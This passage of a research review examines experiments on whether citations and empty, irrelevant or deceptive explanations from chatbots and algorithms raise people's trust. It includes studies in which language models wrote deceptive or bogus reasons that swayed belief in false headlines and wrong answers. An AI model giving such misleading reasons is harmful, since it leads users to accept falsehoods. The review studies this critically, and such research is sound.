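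People saw the answers in screenshots and couldn't open the sources, so comparing the icons with the plain answer nearly isolates the effect of a citation's presence. People who saw the icons did not find the answer significantly more accurate, or trust the chatbot significantly more, than people who saw the plain answer. The icons led to more trust than a confidence percentage did, but that comparison doesn't show whether the icons raised trust or the percentage lowered it.

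This result is compatible with Li and Aral's. Judging by the number of participants, each of the two groups had about 520 people, enough to detect a difference of about 0.17 standard deviations in most cases. An effect of 0.08 standard deviations, like that of Li and Aral's links, would usually go undetected.

Once Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was correct, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on trust, while the correctness of the answer changed trust by almost two standard deviations. Citations may therefore influence trust only when people don't know whether the answer is right, which is when they most need a reliable guide.

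### When checking takes effort

The same researchers interviewed eight chatbot users and surveyed 1,000 more. One interviewee said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Another admitted to skipping the sources when in a rush. In the survey, 94.7% said they sometimes but not always verified AI answers, and reviewing the chatbot's sources was among the most common methods. This is consistent with the 9.8% in Ding and colleagues' experiment, because someone who checks one answer in twenty also verifies sometimes.

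In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people using the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy to participants, who felt no need to check the citations. When participants did check facts, they often used the same sources as the AI, which could confirm that it had reported a source correctly but could not reveal an error in the source. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it illustrates this behaviour but doesn't show how common it is.

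Chatbot design may be partly responsible. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine systems and concluded that current designs often reduce references to "static decorations". Several of Warren and colleagues' interviewees wanted the relevant passage quoted beside the claim so they wouldn't have to search a whole page for it.

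Citations can help people judge answers when the evidence is relevant and easy to inspect. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a data analysis chatbot whose citations opened a small window showing the steps and results behind each claim. Compared with no explanation, these citations tended to make people rate correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate. A link that people don't check can't have this effect, because it looks the same beside true and false claims. The citations also made people more sceptical of incorrect claims than explanations in program code did, probably because the steps were easier to follow. For correct claims, there was no evidence that citations worked better than code.

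## Invented, irrelevant and illogical written reasons

Besides citing sources, chatbots write out reasons in full, and these can be worthless even when they have content. Most of the texts in the following experiments are persuasive falsehoods, which may convince people through their content. A few just restate the AI's verdict or contain almost no information, and only those directly test the effect of an empty explanation.

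### Winners and losers at Eurovision

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to judge whether each of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last, after reading the lyrics and hearing 20 seconds of the song. After judging all ten, participants saw the predictions of "ABBA-cadabra", supposedly an AI that knew only the artist, the country and the lyrics. Half of them also saw a reason for each prediction.

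No AI made the predictions. The researchers' software generated them from each participant's own answers, so that they contradicted about half of those answers and were right five times out of ten. The researchers then picked a random line from each song and had ChatGPT explain how that line had led to the prediction. One explanation interpreted an Austrian singer's line about having thought it was too late as a sign of perseverance, and predicted a win. It also praised the singer's delivery and the upbeat tempo, which an AI that had only read the lyrics could not have known. These texts, which Spillner and colleagues call "bogus explanations", are persuasive but false rather than empty.

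When a prediction contradicted their choice, people switched to it only about 8% of the time, whether or not they saw reasons. Seven of the 40 people who saw reasons switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who saw none. According to the abstract, fewer people followed the AI when it gave bogus reasons, but a difference of three people could easily be chance (p = .59 on Fisher's exact test).

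The groups also differed before they saw any predictions. The group that would later see reasons took longer to choose and got 70% of its choices right, compared with 63% for the other group. Three of its members knew several of the songs, and one knew all the winners. The group therefore had better grounds for keeping its answers, whatever the AI predicted.

Reported trust, by contrast, was higher with reasons, with a median of −0.22 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with −0.55 without them. However, only 31 of the 80 participants filled in that questionnaire, and on another question the group with reasons was more pessimistic about the AI's chances of picking the next Eurovision winner. About two thirds of the 23 people who commented on the reasons found them plausible, though some of these added that the AI had too little information, and nobody pointed out that it had described music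 it could not hear.

### Strokes, rain and drinking water

Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Unexplainable*, found that misleading reasons made people follow an unreliable system. Their 162 participants helped a program called SAL3 label data on two of three topics: whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a place in Australia, and whether water was safe to drink. For each of eight cases, participants read a list of measurements, made a guess and rated their confidence. They then saw SAL3's prediction, with or without an explanation, and kept or changed their guess.

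SAL3 guessed at random, and the researchers chose cases so that it was right half the time. They wrote a second program that justified its guesses with two kinds of explanation.

The first kind cited similar cases, for example that a woman had a low risk of stroke because 86.36% of people with similar values did too, and listed those values. The figure came from real records, but SAL3 had not used them. Readers also couldn't tell how many similar people there were, or what share of everyone in the records had a low risk. These explanations contain some information, but they are selective and give a false account of SAL3.

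The second kind is much closer to a placebic explanation. It stated that SAL3 predicted rain because it would have predicted no rain "if the values for the critical features below were different". Readers would expect that of any system that predicts from measurements. The text named the supposedly critical features, such as wind speed, but didn't explain why they pointed to rain.

When SAL3 contradicted a participant's guess, the odds of switching to its prediction were about twice as high with an explanation as without one (odds ratio 2.18, 95% confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). People who saw explanations were also more confident in their final answers (p = .037) and more inclined to agree that they trusted the system (p = .005). The evidence is weakest for switching, because the confidence interval nearly includes 1, which would mean no effect.

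Each kind of explanation accompanied six of the twelve cases, but the paper combines them in its analysis. The near-empty explanations may have had as much effect as the others, or none. Analyzing the two kinds separately would have allowed this study of misleading reasons to partly test empty ones as well.

The kind of explanation was also a clue to whether SAL3 was right, though participants had no way of using it. The software cited similar cases only when at least 60% of them matched SAL3's guess, and otherwise gave the second kind of explanation. As a result, SAL3 was right in four of the six cases with the first kind and two of the six with the second. Someone who knew this could have got eight of the twelve cases right by accepting SAL3's guess when it came with the first kind and rejecting it when it came with the second.

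### Why people followed SAL3 but not ABBA-cadabra

The results may not conflict. In the Eurovision study, the odds of ever switching were 0.64 times as high with reasons as without, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.9. A modest increase in switching would fit both studies, although they counted switches differently. Reported trust was also higher with reasons in both studies, though the Eurovision evidence for this is thin.

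If the difference is real, the tasks could explain it. Most people have opinions about songs, and participants in the Eurovision study did better than chance without help. They had also heard the music, whereas they believed ABBA-cadabra had been given only the lyrics. Few people can tell whether a list of chemical concentrations describes safe water, and SAL3 appeared to have the same information as its users. The written reasons also differed, and a percentage from medical records sounds more like evidence than an interpretation of one line in a song.

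The procedure may also have mattered. Participants in the Eurovision study committed to ten answers before they saw any predictions, then reviewed all their answers together. SAL3's users saw a prediction straight after each guess and had to say whether they wanted to change their guess, which may have made changing seem more normal.

Sadeghi and colleagues argue that explanations raise trust mainly when people can't judge the output themselves. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it had no easy task for comparison. Its results for different levels of confidence give the idea little support. People who were unsure of their guess switched far more often than people who were sure, but explanations did not have a significantly larger effect on the unsure group. Explanations increased switching most among people who were fairly confident, from under 25% of cases to over 50%.

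### How far a bare verdict moves people

An AI's answer can change someone's mind even without a reason. *Right, No Matter Why* (Sergeeva, Sergeeva and colleagues, 2023) measured this with 300 US adults and ten statements about health, such as the claim that coughing can stop a heart attack. Participants rated each statement from −10 (certainly incorrect) to 10 (certainly correct), saw an AI's verdict on it and rated it again. The AI was wrong about five of the ten statements.

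One group saw only the AI's verdict that, based on the system's data, a statement was likely to be true or false. Depending on the statement, between 43% and 67% of this group moved their rating towards the verdict. The average movement was between 1.6 and 3.7 points on the 21-point scale. Some people might have changed their ratings just because they were rating the statements again, and there was no comparison group that rated them twice without seeing a verdict. But chance changes would go in both directions and mostly cancel out, so they can't explain why the average moved towards the AI's verdict on every statement.

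A second group also saw a deliberately poor reason, and a third saw a plausible one written by ChatGPT. Averaged over the ten statements, the results were:

| The AI gave | Moved towards the verdict | Changed sides or formed a view |
|---|---|---|
| A bare verdict | 57.5% | 24.3% |
| A verdict and a poor reason | 59.6% | 24.9% |
| A verdict and a plausible reason | 68.8% | 35.2% |

If the poor reasons are treated as a stand-in for placebic ones, the presence of a reason had an effect of about 2 percentage points, and its content had an effect of about 9. Both are small next to the 57.5% who moved without any reason. An experiment that measured only how many people agreed with an AI after reading its explanation would overstate the explanation's effect, because much of the agreement would be due to the verdict.

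Sergeeva and colleagues conclude that bad explanations are as good as none, but they did not run an equivalence test. If two answers by the same person correlate at 0.1, the 95% interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −4 to +8 points, so the bad explanations could have had a modest effect in either direction.

They also varied. The table groups seven of them by kind and shows the percentage of people who moved towards the verdict. The other three don't fit neatly into any group.

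| Statement (and the AI's verdict) | The poor reason | Kind | Bare verdict | Poor reason | Plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heart attack is the same as a cardiac arrest (false) | They are not the same, though both are serious | Empty | 65 | 71 | 78 |
| Women who live together have synchronised cycles (true) | The exact cause needs more research | Nearly empty | 54 | 58 | 64 |
| A shower sobers you up (true) | Soda sobers you up | Irrelevant | 53 | 41 | 73 |
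| Pink Himalayan salt is healthier than table salt (false) | No source mentions benefits for cats | Irrelevant | 63 | 63 | 65 |
| Diabetics can eat sweets in moderation (true) | Cucumber is fairly safe for them | Irrelevant | 56 | 52 | 67 |
| Coughing can stop a heart attack (true) | Recent research suggests that it may help | Persuasive falsehood | 66 | 79 | 89 |
| Food causes type 1 diabetes (true) | A study linked sugary drinks to it | Persuasive falsehood | 58 | 69 | 81 |

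Compared with a bare verdict, the two empty or nearly empty reasons swayed about 5 percentage points more people on average, the irrelevant ones about 5 points fewer, and the persuasive falsehoods about 12 points more. One would expect this order if readers took in the content of the reasons. But each percentage comes from only about 100 people, so a gap of 7 points on a single statement is no larger than its standard error. The reason about coughing was the only poor one with a significant effect (p = .044), and one such result in ten tests is unsurprising. The table hints at what to test next, but it doesn't establish that empty reasons work.

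In the group with poor reasons, 29% complained that the answers did not match the questions. But they had still seen a verdict, and someone can dismiss an irrelevant reason, such as a remark about cucumber, while assuming that the system has grounds for its answer.

When the AI's verdict was wrong, plausible reasons misled participants the most. Before seeing the verdict, participants in each group were on average right about three of the five statements that the AI got wrong. A wrong verdict alone did not reverse any of these three judgments. Adding poor reasons reversed one, and adding plausible reasons reversed all three.

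### Headlines and reasons that do not follow

Logic is another feature that readers might ignore if any text that looks like a reason will do. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, had 589 people in the US rate 20 news headlines each, for a total of 11,780 ratings. (An earlier version, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, gives totals of 1,192 people and 23,840 ratings because it also counts people who judged trivia.)

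Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. One group of 289 people saw only the verdicts, while another group of 300 also read reasons written by GPT-3, an early language model. The table shows the average final ratings, calculated from the coefficients in the paper.

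| Headline | AI's verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Correct | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | Wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | Correct | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | Wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Belief in false headlines was 0.71 points higher after a wrong verdict than after a correct one when no reason was given, and 1.03 points higher when reasons were given. Danry and colleagues report the difference, 0.32, as the added effect of a deceptive explanation. Adding a deceptive reason to a wrong verdict raised belief in false headlines by 0.25 points and lowered belief in true ones by the same amount. The paper reports a further fall of 0.72 for true headlines, but that number is an interaction term in the regression, not the size of the fall.

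The verdict again affected ratings more than the reason did. A wrong verdict with a deceptive reason made the typical reader less sceptical of false headlines but not convinced by them, as the average rating stayed below the midpoint of 3.

The abstract also states that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did, because ratings moved further after them. But people who already lean towards the right answer have less room to move in that direction. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up only one point but down three. The larger movement therefore doesn't prove that the deceptive texts were better written or more convincing.

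Danry and colleagues sorted the reasons by whether they were logically valid, meaning that if the reason were true, the verdict would have to be true too. One false headline was that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and then delete it. The researchers classed the deceptive reason, that Musk had offered to buy Facebook, as valid. Another false headline was that the Biden administration was begging Donald Trump for the nuclear command codes. The deceptive reason was that, according to the Trump campaign, Biden was running and hiding from his record. The researchers classed this reason as invalid because it has nothing to do with nuclear codes.

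Both examples have content, but the first is a persuasive falsehood and the second is irrelevant in roughly the same way as the remark about cucumber. The Musk example also shows that the researchers applied their definition loosely, because an offer to buy Facebook would not prove a plan to delete it.

For false headlines, invalid reasons reduced the effect of deception. With valid reasons, belief was 0.92 points higher after a deceptive explanation than after an honest one. With invalid reasons, it was only 0.57 points higher, and the difference of 0.35 is significant (p = .02). The average rating after a deceptive explanation was about 2.58 with a valid reason and 2.35 with an invalid one. A wrong verdict alone produced a similar rating of 2.39, so adding an invalid reason seems to have had no further effect.

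For true headlines, the validity of a deceptive explanation made almost no difference. The average rating was about 2.48 after valid explanations and 2.46 after invalid ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that an argument needs to be logical to convince people of a falsehood, but not to make them doubt a truth.

This comparison has two serious weaknesses. The paper states that it covers only ratings made after an explanation, but the regression table lists all 11,780 ratings, about half of which came from people who saw no explanation. The averages are also inconsistent. Deceptive explanations of false headlines left an average rating of 2.64 in the main analysis, but that figure should lie between the averages for the valid ones (2.58) and the invalid ones (2.35). The validity analysis probably included ratings from people who had seen no explanation.

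The other weakness is that each headline had only one deceptive reason. Of the 11 false headlines, four came with a valid reason and seven with an invalid one. The seven included claims that the US had hanged former vice-president Dick Cheney at Guantanamo Bay and that Barack and Michelle Obama were divorcing after a shocking revelation. People may have resisted these stories because they were absurd, whatever reason the AI gave. Writing both a valid and an invalid reason for every headline, and assigning them at random, would have separated the effect of the reason's logic from the effect of the story's credibility.

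The 2024 version offers some further support for the idea that readers respond to an apparent connection. Danry and colleagues had a later model, GPT-4, estimate how strongly the public would think each reason supported its verdict. Belief in false headlines rose with that estimate, but not significantly with GPT-4's estimate of how true the reason would seem. This finding has the same weakness because it relies on the same 11 headlines.

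For trivia, such as whether SOS stands for "Save Our Ship", adding a deceptive reason to a wrong verdict had no detectable further effect. Participants' ratings of false statements averaged 2.29 after a correct verdict, 3.48 after a wrong verdict alone, and 3.47 after a wrong verdict with a reason. Danry and colleagues suggest that people have less at stake in trivia and need no explanation to accept an answer. People may also know too little about most trivia questions to resist a verdict given without a reason, so adding one would change their ratings less.

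### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

The texts on headlines came from an old model and were often clumsy. Palod and colleagues tested more fluent ones in May 2026. The participants had finished high school. The questions came from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, so most participants could follow the subject but not solve the problem. They earned 25 cents for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong.

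The five groups saw the answers in different forms. One saw only the answer. Another saw the model's reasoning trace, which is the text it generates before answering, and a third saw a summary of that trace. The fourth read an argument that the answer was correct, and the fifth read arguments for and against it. The table shows the percentage of answers that people accepted.

| What people saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Gap |
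|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 54.2 | 60.4 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning trace | 54.0 | 75.0 | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 51.0 | 66.0 | 15.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 58.0 | 74.0 | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 46.9 | 67.7 | 20.8 |

The last column measures how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who accepted everything or guessed would have a gap of about zero.

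Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against genuinely improved this ability. People who read the reasoning trace had almost the same gap between how often they accepted right and wrong answers, and both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly. People who read the summary also accepted right answers more often and wrong ones less often than people who saw the answer alone. Those who read the arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often, which matters most when a mistake has serious consequences.

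Even that advantage is uncertain. The 25 people in each group judged four wrong answers each, so the 7-point drop from 54.2% to 46.9% is about as large as its standard error. The improvement in the gap is about one and a half standard errors. Presenting both sides is a promising way to make people more critical, but a larger study would have to confirm this.

All of these explanations had content. A one-sided argument is persuasive but false if it supports a wrong answer, and may contain correct physics if it supports a right one. Readers can learn where an answer might fail from the arguments for and against it, but not from a placebic sentence.

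The ratings of the explanations are more relevant to the effect of form. After each problem, participants rated whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They rated the one-sided arguments highest, finding them helpful in 83% of cases, compared with only 56.5% for the reasoning traces. But a second model wrote the arguments afterwards, while the traces came from the model that gave the answers, though a trace may still misrepresent how that model worked.

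## Why an empty explanation might raise trust, and when it fails

The experiments on algorithms have produced conflicting results about whether an uninformative explanation raises trust. They also differ in what they showed people and what they measured. In the table below, "unclear" means chance could easily account for the difference, and a dash means the experiment lacks the comparison or no overall figure is available.

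| Experiment | Kind of emptiness | Could users see it? | Outcome | Sample | Effect of presence | Effect of content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | Circular, with a promise | Yes | Reported trust (1–5) | 10 per group | +1.3 | +0.4 (unclear) |
| Ooge and colleagues | Circular | Yes | Reported trust (average) | 12–13 per group | None detected | Positive |
| Ooge and colleagues | Circular | Yes | Recommendations accepted | Up to 13 per group | Positive (weak evidence) | – |
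| Lai and Tan | Random highlights | Hardly | Predictions followed | 80 per group | +9.0 points | +5.3 points |
| Chu and colleagues | Random heatmap | Yes | Distance from machine's guess | About 83 per group | None detected | None detected |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | Random or irrelevant features | Apparently | Revenue lost | 3 analysts | None detected | None detected |
| Nourani and colleagues | Meaningless boxes | Yes | Perceived accuracy | About 10 per group | Negative | Positive |
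| Papenmeier and colleagues | Random highlights | Often | Reported trust | 30–38 per group | −0.42 to −0.07 | −0.03 to +0.42 |
| Lee and colleagues | Placebic text | Unknown | Suspicion of an AI moderator | About 64 per group | None detected | – |
| Pias and colleagues | Circular | Yes | Agreement with labels | About 225 in all | No overall rise; a fall for some people | – |
| Shymanski and colleagues, retirement | Restatement | Yes | Satisfaction with practice (1–7) | 63 per group | About +0.25 (unclear) | About +0.3 (unclear) |
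| Shymanski and colleagues, retirement | Restatement | Yes | Error on the test | 63 per group | 0.18 years worse (unclear) | 0.53 years better |
| Ding and colleagues | Random citations | Only by checking | Reported trust (1–10) | 87–110 per group | +0.13 to +0.26 (unclear) | +0.27 (unclear) |
| Li and Aral | One broken or irrelevant link | Only by checking | Reported trust (1–7) | 785 with links | – | +0.02 (unclear) |
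| Spillner and colleagues | Invented reasons | Rarely | People who ever switched | 40 per group | −7.5 points (unclear) | – |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | Selective or nearly empty reasons | Hardly | Odds of switching | 162 in all | 2.2 times as high | – |
| Sergeeva and colleagues | Empty, irrelevant or false reasons | Often | Moved towards the verdict | About 100 per group | +2 points (unclear) | +9 points |

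Few of the researchers asked people whether an explanation looked empty, so most entries in the third column are guesses based on the materials. The reasons in the Eurovision study and many of those given by SAL3 had some content, so their figures don't isolate the effect of simply having an explanation.

An uninformative explanation clearly helped in only a few rows and did harm in two. Five accounts of how people respond to reasons might explain this pattern.

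### Responding to the form of a reason

According to Langer's script account, people recognise the form of a reason and respond without examining its content. An empty explanation should therefore raise trust about as much as a real one, no matter how obviously empty it is.

The trust scores from the diet app come closest to matching this prediction. But true highlights on hotel reviews raised reliance more than random ones did, and plausible reasons for health claims swayed more people than poor reasons did. The account also can't explain why meaningless boxes and random words lowered people's opinion of a classifier, since people who ignored them would have had no reason to think less of it. Even in the diet study, most people's reasons for choosing or refusing the salad showed that they had read the text.

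Rating 40 boxes may have made Nourani and colleagues' students unusually attentive. That doesn't explain the result of the tweet experiment, where nobody had to rate the highlights one by one.

A milder version of the account is that people skim a reason and object only if something looks wrong. This would explain why an absurd highlight does more harm than a bland sentence. If so, bland sentences should help fairly reliably, but they did not detectably raise reported trust in the mathematics app or satisfaction with the retirement lessons. Those studies could have missed a small benefit.

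### Taking a reason as a sign of competence

People might instead learn nothing from an empty reason but still conclude that the system has a proper one or that its makers took care. Shymanski and colleagues based their predictions about satisfaction partly on this idea. They expected users to see any explanation as an attempt to make a complex model clearer.

This can be a sensible inference. If good systems give reasons more often than poor ones do, a reason is evidence of a good system:

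odds that the system is good, after seeing a reason = odds before × (share of good systems that give such a reason ÷ share of poor systems that do)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of good systems and 40% of poor ones give some reason. Someone who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a system is good should raise that to 67% when it gives a reason. If 95% of both kinds give reasons, as may soon be true of chatbots, the estimate should stay at 50%. If 5% of good systems but 20% of poor ones would give an absurd reason, seeing one should lower the estimate to 20%.

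If this account is right, a reason should raise trust when it looks respectable and lower it when it looks wrong. Other signs of competence should be able to substitute for a reason, and a reason should matter less to people who already have them. This fits the results for hotel reviews, where a bare accuracy figure worked about as well as random shading. It also fits the age-guessing experiment, where people already had a description of the network's performance and random heatmaps had no detectable effect.

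The account doesn't easily explain why reading Google's description of its AI summaries left trust almost unchanged, unless the limitations listed in the description cancelled out the reassurance. It also doesn't explain why people high in neuroticism agreed less with an AI that gave a harmless circular reason, or why students accepted more exercises after an empty reason without reporting more trust.

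### Supplying the missing reason

People may see a pattern in random highlights and mistake it for the machine's reasoning. In *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust*, Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues (2022) argue that designers of visual explanations should allow for people's readiness to see structure, logic and patterns. They draw on the Gestalt principles of perception, which describe how people group things that are close together, complete partial shapes, and look first at whatever stands out. The paper proposes ways to design explanations but doesn't test whether people invent reasons.

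If people supply the content of an empty explanation themselves, they need something to interpret. Highlighted words, unexplained numbers and links give them that, but "because the algorithm calculated it" gives them almost nothing. People must also know too little to reject the pattern they find. Random highlighting in hotel reviews meets both conditions, as do the unlabelled numbers that led people to think a robot was intelligent.

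Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment by Chromik and colleagues that is consistent with this account. People who read inadequate explanations of a model's individual outputs thought they understood the model, but rated their understanding lower after being tested on it. They may have filled the gaps with guesses that the test exposed, though people can also overrate their understanding without forming a particular theory of how the model works.

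The account fails for the diet app, where the circular reason left little to interpret, and it can't explain why a bare accuracy figure worked as well as random shading. A direct test would be to ask people who had seen random highlights what the highlighted words had in common. If the account is right, those who named a pattern should have followed the machine more often than those who found none.

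### Expecting a reason and marking down its absence

An empty explanation may appear to raise trust only because giving no explanation lowers it. People who expect an app to give reasons for its decisions may trust it less when it doesn't, and an empty sentence may be enough to prevent that.

In the diet study, half of the people who got no explanation gave a neutral answer about trust. That looks more like having no opinion than disappointment, though nobody asked them whether they had expected an explanation. Lee and colleagues' news site seems a better example of people expecting one, because readers tend to want a reason when a moderator deletes comments, and they suspected the AI more than the human when it gave none. But if any reason were enough, the empty one should have reduced their suspicion, and no reduction was detected.

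People may also trust a system less when the reason it gives is visibly wrong. Papenmeier and colleagues call this an "expectation mismatch". It could explain why even faithful highlights lowered trust in their best classifier, if people expect an algorithm to highlight the words a person would.

Unlike the script account, this one explains the falls in trust. It explains the hotel review results less well, because an accuracy figure raised reliance there even though it would not satisfy someone waiting for a reason. It also predicts that people will object to charts that contradict an applicant's CV, but in Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment such charts did not make wrong scores seem more unexpected.

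Researchers could test whether an empty explanation raises trust or a missing one lowers it by telling some participants in advance that no version of the app gives reasons. If the difference in trust comes from people expecting an explanation, those who get none should then report as much trust as those who get an empty one.

### Questions that prompt the answer

A questionnaire that mentions explanations may lead people to judge a system by whether it gave any. The diet study asked participants whether they agreed that "the explanations within the app" had made the algorithm more understandable, and that their scope and content were "just right". One of the ten people who had seen no explanation agreed with each statement, compared with eight of the ten who had seen placebic explanations.

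If such questions produce the effect, it should appear mainly in questionnaires and be largest on the questions that mention explanations. The diet study's results don't fit the second prediction. On each of the two questions that mention explanations, seven more people agreed in the placebic group than in the group without explanations, and the gap was also seven people on whether they trusted the algorithm. The prompting would have had to affect answers about trust as much as answers about explanations.

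General goodwill towards the app is not an obvious cause either. Nine of the ten people without explanations strongly agreed that the app was easy to use, compared with six in the placebic group, although the first group's score was so high that the placebic group had little room to exceed it.

The behavioural results are the strongest evidence against this account. Random shading changed how people labelled hotel reviews, and the mathematics students followed more recommendations when given an empty reason, without reporting more trust. Prompting could still inflate some results, though the statement Palod and colleagues used, "I trust the AI system's outputs", doesn't mention explanations.

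The second of the five accounts explains the most rows of the table, mainly because it allows trust to either rise or fall. That also makes it easy to fit to any result after the fact. To test it properly, researchers would need to have other people rate how sensible each explanation looks, then use those ratings to predict whether trust will rise or fall.

### Irrelevant neuroscience in bad explanations

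Psychologists have studied a similar effect without computers. In 2008, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of 18 psychological findings on a scale from −3 to 3. Good explanations gave a cause, whereas bad ones only restated the finding. Some versions of each also included a remark about the brain that explained nothing (design described in Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024, *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*).

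One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The bad explanation for this was that people make more mistakes when they judge other people's knowledge. The neuroscience version included the claim that brain scans point to circuitry in the frontal lobe.

The 2008 study tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts.

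In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor tested whether the effect was peculiar to neuroscience. Their 259 participants, who were Mechanical Turk workers and undergraduates, each rated 12 explanations drawn from six sciences. For half of the participants, every explanation included an irrelevant detail from a more basic science. One biology question was why male lizards bob their heads at other males. The bad explanation was that they are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season. The added detail was that aggression goes with higher testosterone. The four versions of each explanation (good or bad, with or without the detail) differed in length by no more than four words, and experts confirmed that the bad ones explained nothing.

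Good explanations averaged 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. The irrelevant detail raised the overall average from 1.04 to 1.26, so the quality of an explanation made over five times as much difference as the detail. Among the Mechanical Turk workers, the detail raised the average for bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, but for good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80. Among the undergraduates, the detail's effect showed no such difference between good and bad explanations.

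These experiments gave every group an explanation, so they can't measure the effect of having one. They show the effect of adding an irrelevant detail to an explanation that is already empty.

The results count against the idea that people respond only to an explanation's form. Hopkins and colleagues told participants that the explanations varied in quality, asked them to judge the logic, and excluded anyone who failed attention checks. The remaining participants were reading the explanations and could tell good ones from bad ones of the same length, but many still gave credit for a detail that explained nothing.

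The best-fitting account is that people take the detail as a sign that somebody knows the underlying mechanism. In a later study, *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) asked 82 people which research methods would help to explain various findings. Participants mostly chose methods from the same science as the finding or the next most basic one. People therefore seem to expect useful information from the next most basic science, and may assume that a detail from it is useful. Impressive vocabulary is a less likely cause, because Hopkins and colleagues report that in earlier work "brain scans" had as much effect as "fMRI imaging".

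Readers might also be filling in a missing step, such as the idea that testosterone makes lizards bob their heads. That would explain why the detail helped bad explanations most among the Mechanical Turk workers. Neither account predicts the result for social science, where adding psychology lowered the average from 1.13 to 0.90. Participants rated psychology as more rigorous and prestigious than social science, so prestige alone can't be the cause.

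*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (2015) found that longer explanations were more satisfying, and that neuroscience added to satisfaction independently of length. Placebic sentences in software also add length, so comparing them with no text can't separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its length.

There may be no wider effect in which details from any more basic science make an explanation more satisfying. *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments that failed to reproduce it, some of them with identical materials. FORRT's atlas of replications lists another failure (p = .376) in its entry *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. That attempt also failed to detect the much larger difference between good and bad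 explanations (p = .062), so it may have been too small to be informative.

The evidence for neuroscience in particular is firmer. A meta-analysis by Bennett and McLaughlin, which Väth and colleagues cite, combined 60 experiments with 13,800 participants and found a mild effect. The effect was stronger when people rated their satisfaction or understanding than when they gave jury verdicts. Uninformative explanations in software may likewise affect ratings more than decisions, although the mathematics app is evidence against this.

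### Which conditions matter

Comparing two experiments can suggest that a condition matters, but the experiments usually differ in other ways too. Varying only that condition within one experiment gives better evidence.

None of the experiments in the table varied how much people stood to lose. Eiband and colleagues suggested repeating their study with high-risk decisions, such as medical ones. The copying machine experiment did vary the size of the favour, and the empty reason seemed to help only with small ones. But the difference between small and big favours was uncertain, and the stakes were of another kind, since a big favour takes time, whereas following a bad algorithm reduces accuracy.

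Stakes might explain why an empty reason raised trust in the diet app, where nothing was at stake, while meaningless features had no effect on fraud analysts judging real transactions. But the analysts were also experts, saw a different kind of explanation and worked through hundreds of cases. SAL3's explanations increased switching even on serious topics such as strokes and drinking water, although no one's health depended on the answers.

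**Ease of checking.** Experiments rarely separate how easily people can check an algorithm's output from how easily they can check its reason. Meaningless highlights had opposite effects in tasks with pictures of cats and dogs, where people could judge both the output and the reason, and in tasks with hotel reviews, where they could judge neither. This is the most suggestive contrast in the table, but it comes from different experiments with different measures.

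When an answer comes with citations, people may find the answer hard to judge but can check the citations with a click. However, participants chose for themselves whether to check. An experiment could resolve more of this by varying both how hard the output is to judge and how obvious it is that the reason is meaningless.

The neuroscience studies provide the best evidence on the role of users' knowledge, though they measured knowledge and couldn't assign it at random. Väth and colleagues had 430 people rate explanations online and recorded their expertise on six levels, from no high school diploma to postdoctoral researchers and lecturers in neuroscience. Adding irrelevant neuroscience to the explanations raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise (p < .001).

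The published coefficients suggest that, for someone with a high school diploma, adding irrelevant neuroscience to an explanation roughly doubled the odds of a higher rating, as much as replacing a bad explanation with a good one. The benefit disappeared somewhere between a degree in natural sciences and a PhD in neuroscience. At the highest level, the irrelevant neuroscience cut the odds by about 40%. These figures assume that the effect changes steadily from one level to the next, which may not hold at the extremes.

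Expertise does not guarantee that someone will recognise a bad explanation. Väth and colleagues found that some experts rated bad explanations two or three out of three, and that expertise did not significantly widen the gap between ratings of good and bad explanations. A 2019 study by Hopkins and colleagues, which they cite, looks more favourable to experts. Its expert participants rated good explanations 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, whereas the mostly lay participants in the earlier experiment rated them 1.76 and 0.53. On those figures, experts differ mainly in rating bad explanations lower.

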